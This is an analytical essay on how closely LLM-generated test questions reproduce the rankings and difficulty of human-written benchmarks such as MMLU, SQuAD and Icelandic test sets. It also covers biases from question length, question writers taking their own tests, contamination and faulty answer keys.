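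Generated tests can't be expected to agree perfectly with human-written ones. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), samples of 200 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full test, so a generated test with the same correlation agrees with MMLU-Pro about as well as those samples do.

### A copy of seven MMLU subjects

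The developers of *YourBench* had their system write new questions on seven MMLU subjects from source documents, then gave eight models both versions. They report a rank correlation of exactly 1 and a score correlation of 0.96 between the models' average results. These are the averages of the seven subject scores they published:

| Model | Original MMLU subjects | Generated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
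| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly and put Qwen2.5 7B second on the copy, which would lower the rank correlation to 0.93. But both reported correlations follow from the subject scores, so the mistake seems to be in the printed averages.

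With only eight models, the perfect match in ranking is partly luck. The second, third and fourth models are only about half a point apart on the copy, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so another set of questions could easily change their order. The copy also shrinks the gaps between the top models. Qwen2.5 7B trails Llama 3 70B by almost six points on the original but by half a point on the copy.

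Over all 56 combinations of model and subject, the score correlation is only 0.38 and the rank correlation 0.30. These are far below the perfect result, mostly because the subjects' relative difficulty differs between the original and the copy. The average model scored 83% in social science and 51% in virology on the original, but 48% and 58% on the copy. Within each subject, the eight models rank much the same on the copy as on the original, with rank correlations from 0.81 in astronomy to 0.98 in international law.

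The generated copy of MMLU is therefore good for ranking these models by strength but bad for identifying which subjects are hard for a model. A company that used it to decide whether a model was more reliable in virology or social science would reach the opposite conclusion from the one it would reach with MMLU.

MMLU's answer may not be the right one. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. The top score in the comparison was 56% on the original virology test and 65% on the generated copy.

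The results on the copy's social science questions are suspicious for a similar reason. Seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%, though they ranged from 80% to 92% on the original. Wrong answer keys would cap scores like this. Hard questions could also lower the scores, but they would probably separate Qwen2.5 72B from Qwen1 7B by more than six points.

A later version of *YourBench* recreated MMLU-Pro and tested 86 models, whose scores on the two versions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. This is much better evidence than eight models can give. However, the models ranged from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easy to get. The correlation among the best ten models would be more useful to someone choosing between them.

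### Thirteen models on twelve sets of questions

Majurski and Matuszek compared the two in more detail, having models write new questions from 100 passages in each of twelve question sets, including SQuAD 2.0. Thirteen models then answered the generated questions and the human-written ones, which Llama-4-Maverick had rewritten to stand alone. The first row of the table combines questions written by five models, and the other rows show a selection of the thirteen models they tried as question writers.

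| Question writer | Multiple choice: score correlation | Multiple choice: rank correlation | Open questions: score correlation | Open questions: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five writers combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
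| Phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The score correlation uses one data point for each combination of model and question set, while the rank correlation compares the models' averages over all twelve sets. As with the MMLU copy, averaging hides a lot of disagreement, which helps explain why the two correlations for the same test are 0.74 and 0.91.

With only thirteen models, the margin of error is also wide. By a standard approximation, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 0.97 for the 0.91 and about 0.1 to 0.87 for the 0.61.

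Majurski and Matuszek conclude that their findings hold for both multiple-choice and open questions, but the rank correlations don't fit this very well. They are lower for open questions with ten of the thirteen writers, and the combined test's correlation drops from 0.91 to 0.61. One possible reason is that a judging model grades the open answers, and it can change the order if it gives higher grades to some models' styles of answering.

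Their tests on recent documents show a similar pattern. On two of these documents, Google's Gemma-3 models ranked in the middle on multiple-choice questions, but the 12B and 27B versions beat every other model on open questions. These two models may be better at composing answers, or the judge may have graded them leniently. Having people grade a sample of the responses would help determine which explanation is right.

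The test written by GPT-4.1 mini failed for a simpler reason. Nearly every model scored close to 100%, so one or two questions can decide a model's rank. The rank correlation was still 0.75, so the test preserved part of the order, but it would be useless for measuring how far apart two models are.

More capable models don't always write better questions. GPT-4.1 did worse than Gemma-3-27B on all four measures, and its questions were less varied than most. Llama-4-Maverick's strong result on multiple choice surprised Majurski and Matuszek. The model may have had an advantage because it also rewrote the human questions and invented most of their wrong options, so both tests reflected its style. But they tried two other models for the rewriting and found only minimal differences, which makes this explanation less likely.

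They also used the OpenStax textbooks to generate new versions of six MMLU-Pro subjects. Models' scores on the new and original versions had a correlation of 0.78, and their ranks had a correlation of 0.83, even though an estimated 7.5% of the new items were faulty and they did not try to match the topics of the original questions. This trial was fairer in one respect, because gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the questions, was not among the tested models.

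The paper's highest rank correlations, 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.97 for open questions, are between two generated tests on the recent documents, which had no human-written questions. Two tests from the same pipeline will share its quirks, so these correlations show consistency rather than agreement with human-written tests.

### Long questions are easier

Most of the models that wrote questions in this comparison produced longer ones than people did. They were prompted to include everything a reader needs to understand the question without the passage, and some included an extreme amount of context. Majurski and Matuszek found that models tended to score higher on these longer questions than on the human ones, and scores on the test written by GPT-4.1 mini were well above the trend. They found no such pattern for answer length.

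The Louisbourg question is a mild case. Its mentions of Cape Breton Island and Quebec don't give away the year, but they could help a model recall the right campaign.

Some long questions contain much of the answer. One physics question that Majurski and Matuszek present as high quality asks why a pion, a particle exchanged between protons and neutrons, can carry the strong nuclear force without anyone observing it directly. The question mentions the pion's "fleeting existence" and the formula ΔE·Δt ≥ ħ/2, which relates energy to time. In the answer key, the pion exists too briefly to be observed, with the time limit taken from that same formula. A tested model could work out much of this answer from the question alone. The inequality is also backwards in the key, which gives Δt ≤ ħ/(2ΔE), but the reviewers accepted it.

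Shortening the same questions and retesting the models would show whether length itself raises the scores or the writers of long questions chose easier facts. It would also show whether the extra detail changes the models' ranking. If the extra detail helps weak models most, because strong ones would have recalled the fact without it, a generated test will understate the differences between models.

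### Whether people would ask such questions

A benchmark score is often used to predict how well a system will serve its users, so the benchmark's questions should resemble the ones those users ask. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) studied systems that search an organisation's documents before answering. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same prompt each time to write questions from coronavirus research papers, then compared these with questions experts had written on the same collection.

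In the small sample that Filice and colleagues print, the experts' questions average about 6.5 words and the model's about 19. The experts' questions include "What is RANBP2?" and "Where did SARS-CoV-2 originate?" All three of the model's questions have two parts. One asks what the main routes of transmission were early in the Wuhan outbreak and which of them mattered more.

Their tool, DataMorgana, has the test maker describe the expected questions in advance. For the coronavirus papers, this description had three parts:

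- whether a question seeks a short fact or an open explanation
- how it is phrased, in this case naturally and in fewer than ten words
- who is asking, in this case a clinical researcher.

For each item, a program picks a document at random and draws one option from each part, using probabilities the test maker sets. The prompt then asks for a question that fits them all. The resulting questions look much more like the experts' questions, for example "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?"

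These more realistic questions scored lower on whether they could be answered from the document. A judging model gave DataMorgana's coronavirus questions 0.89, compared with 0.98 for those from the fixed prompt. On documents from a government service for citizens, the scores were 0.82 and 0.96. The judge was itself a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each score is based on 200 questions. DataMorgana's scores may be lower because the program picks the kind of question before the model has seen whether the document suits it. Filice and colleagues leave the quality of the answers to later work.

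Copying human questions too closely also reproduces their faults. One of the experts' questions, "What can respiratory viruses cause?", has many correct answers, and another is ungrammatical. The experts were also writing for a dataset, so their questions may differ from those a doctor would ask when short of time.

Long questions could distort comparisons of search systems in particular. A question written from a document tends to repeat its terms, and the more it repeats, the more easily a simple keyword search can find that document. Users who don't know the document will use other words. A test full of long, detailed questions could therefore make keyword search look as good as a system that searches by meaning, even if users would notice a clear difference.

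One way to check a test against real use is to compare it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models their own questions and vote for the better answer. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) did this for automatically built tests whose tasks were putting text in order, filling gaps and predicting what comes next. The best rank correlation was 0.70. The paper presents this as proof that the tests capture realistic capabilities, which seems too strong, given that far less relevant tests correlate better with MMLU. The votes are also an imperfect standard, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

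### Question writers that also take the test

A model may score unusually well on a test that it or a closely related model wrote. One reason is that it earns points when its mistakes match errors in the reference answers. The model that wrote the test may also have chosen topics it handles well, or phrased questions in a way that is easier for related models. The test would then favour these models even if every reference answer were correct.

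Suppose several models each write a test and take all the others. Model A's advantage on its own test can be estimated as:

advantage = (A's score − the other models' average, on A's test) − (A's score − the other models' average, on the remaining tests)

Model A might score 80% on the test it wrote, where the other models average 70%, and 72% on the remaining tests, where the others average 68%. Its advantage on its own test is then 10 − 4 = 6 points, because subtracting its 4-point lead on the remaining tests removes the effect of its general strength. Majurski and Matuszek's set-up, in which thirteen models both write and answer questions, is the kind that is well suited to this calculation.

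Using several models to write the questions reduces how much each model's advantage on its own questions affects its total score. If model A wrote a fifth of the questions, a 6-point advantage on that fifth adds only 1.2 points to its total. That is small compared with the gap between a good model and a bad one, but the leading models often differ by less. Mixing also works less well when the writers come from the same company. The simplest precaution is to leave the writer and closely related models out of the ranking, although a test maker who used the best available models to write the questions will be reluctant to exclude them.

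Qwen2.5 7B ranks at least one place higher on the MMLU copy than on the original in six of the seven subjects. Small gaps between the scores on the copy probably explain this better than a bias towards models from the same families as the question writers. Several of the question writers in the *YourBench* experiments were Qwen2.5 models, but Llama models also wrote questions, and Llama 3 70B fell by at least one place in four subjects.

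### Tested models that have read the source

A tested model may have been trained on the document used to write the questions. This is harmless in a test of general knowledge, but it is a problem when the test is meant to measure reasoning about new material, or when only some of the tested models were trained on the document. The ranking then depends partly on when each model's training data ends.

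Test writers usually choose recent sources so that models won't have seen the text in training. *YourBench*'s collection, Tempora-0325, was new in early 2025, and two of the three documents that Majurski and Matuszek used were newer than their models' training data. But models released in late 2026 have very likely been trained on text from early 2025, so Tempora-0325 can no longer serve this purpose for them.

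Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built *HEUREKABENCH* to test AI agents that analyse biological data. They started with 22 papers published in *Nature* and *Cell* in 2024 and 2025, and had models extract ten findings from each and assemble the code to reproduce them. People then ran the code and kept only the findings whose published results it reproduced. This left 41 findings from 13 papers, which became 50 open and 50 multiple-choice questions.

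Before the final manual review, an automatic filter removed questions that language models could answer from what they had learned in training. Panigrahi and colleagues say that choosing recent papers only partly prevents memorisation, so a second safeguard makes sense. The filter also suits their test, which gives an agent data to analyse, because a question that the agent can answer without looking at the data doesn't measure how well it analyses them.

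The same filter would do more harm in a test of knowledge, because it would remove what the test is meant to measure. It can also raise the share of items with wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and the filter removes every item for which a model gives the stored answer. If the model does so for 70% of the sound items but only 10% of the faulty ones, 291 sound items and 27 faulty ones remain, and the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 8.5%. A manual review after the filter, like the one here, can lower that share again.

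Filtering also changes the ranking. If the filtering model takes the finished test from memory, it faces only questions it has already failed, while an equally good model with different gaps in its knowledge will answer many of them. Models that share the filtering model's gaps also score lower. A model that writes the questions may instead have an advantage, so if one model does both jobs, the two effects can partly cancel, by an amount that is hard to predict. Filtering with a model that isn't in the ranking avoids part of the problem, but ranked models related to it are still at a disadvantage.

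Filtered tests also tend to contain surprising results, because a model can often guess the expected ones. In a multiple-choice test, an agent could then gain points by avoiding the most obvious option.

### How good the human-written tests are

All these comparisons treat the human-written test as the standard, but such tests also contain many errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that reviewers found faults in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions they checked across MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimates that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. On this evidence, the 7.5% fault rate in the generated textbook questions is not much worse than that of one of the most widely used human-written tests, though the reviewers in the two studies applied different criteria.

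EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance found more wrong keys in MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 63.

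One question is about a Chinese-made entertainment system imported into the United States. According to the answer key, both net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that the import lowers net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with a key is therefore a very good sign that the key is wrong, at least when people wrote the key. But it misses many wrong keys, catching only 34 (40%) of the 85 that the earlier review had already corrected. If that rate holds generally, the 63 wrong keys it found imply about 157 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The 6.49% figure is higher partly because it also includes ambiguous and badly worded questions.

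Error rates vary widely between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%) from the Arabic tests the model's developers planned to use. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% for a medical test. The audit couldn't detect faults in items that all the models used for it answered correctly, so some faulty items will have remained.

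Faulty questions affect rankings most when the tested models score close to 100%. Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, have errors. Strong models miss so few of the sound questions that the faulty ones can decide their ranking, which helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 rose so far after the revision. In *From Small to Large*, removing the flagged medical questions hardly changed the ranking, because all the models' scores rose by about the same amount.

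In smaller languages, the quality of a test depends above all on whether people have checked it. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) reviewed samples from twelve Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item valid, flawed (for example, with a spelling mistake) or severely flawed (with a wrong answer or a very poor translation).

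The reviewers found no severely flawed items in their sample of WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted. In a sample of 250 items from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they agreed that none were valid but often disagreed about whether an item was flawed or severely flawed. The choice of translation also matters, since two machine translations of the same science test had 20% and 55% valid items.

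In the most relevant case, MultiWikiQA-IS, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions from Wikipedia articles and nobody checked them. Fewer than half of the 250 sampled items were valid. One invalid item, from an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The reference answer names Salvör's parents, but the article doesn't mention a Sigurjón. The reviewers agreed fairly well on this test, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

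IcelandicQA began in much the same way, with GPT-4o writing questions from Icelandic Wikipedia, but people then checked and corrected the items. A much larger share of its items were valid, though some errors remained. Different models wrote the two tests, so checking may not explain the whole difference. The labels also don't separate bad Icelandic from wrong facts, and a tested model may still answer an awkwardly worded question correctly. Newer models write better Icelandic than these two did, so the share of valid items would probably be higher today.

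Tests made with human involvement can be flawed too. Expert translators are supposed to have translated Belebele, a reading test, but in the Icelandic version the correct option in a list of countries is *kalkúnn*, which means the bird rather than Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation. NQiI was intended for research on search systems, and others later turned it into a benchmark. It pairs a passage about Kim Jong-Un with a question about the capital of Bolivia.
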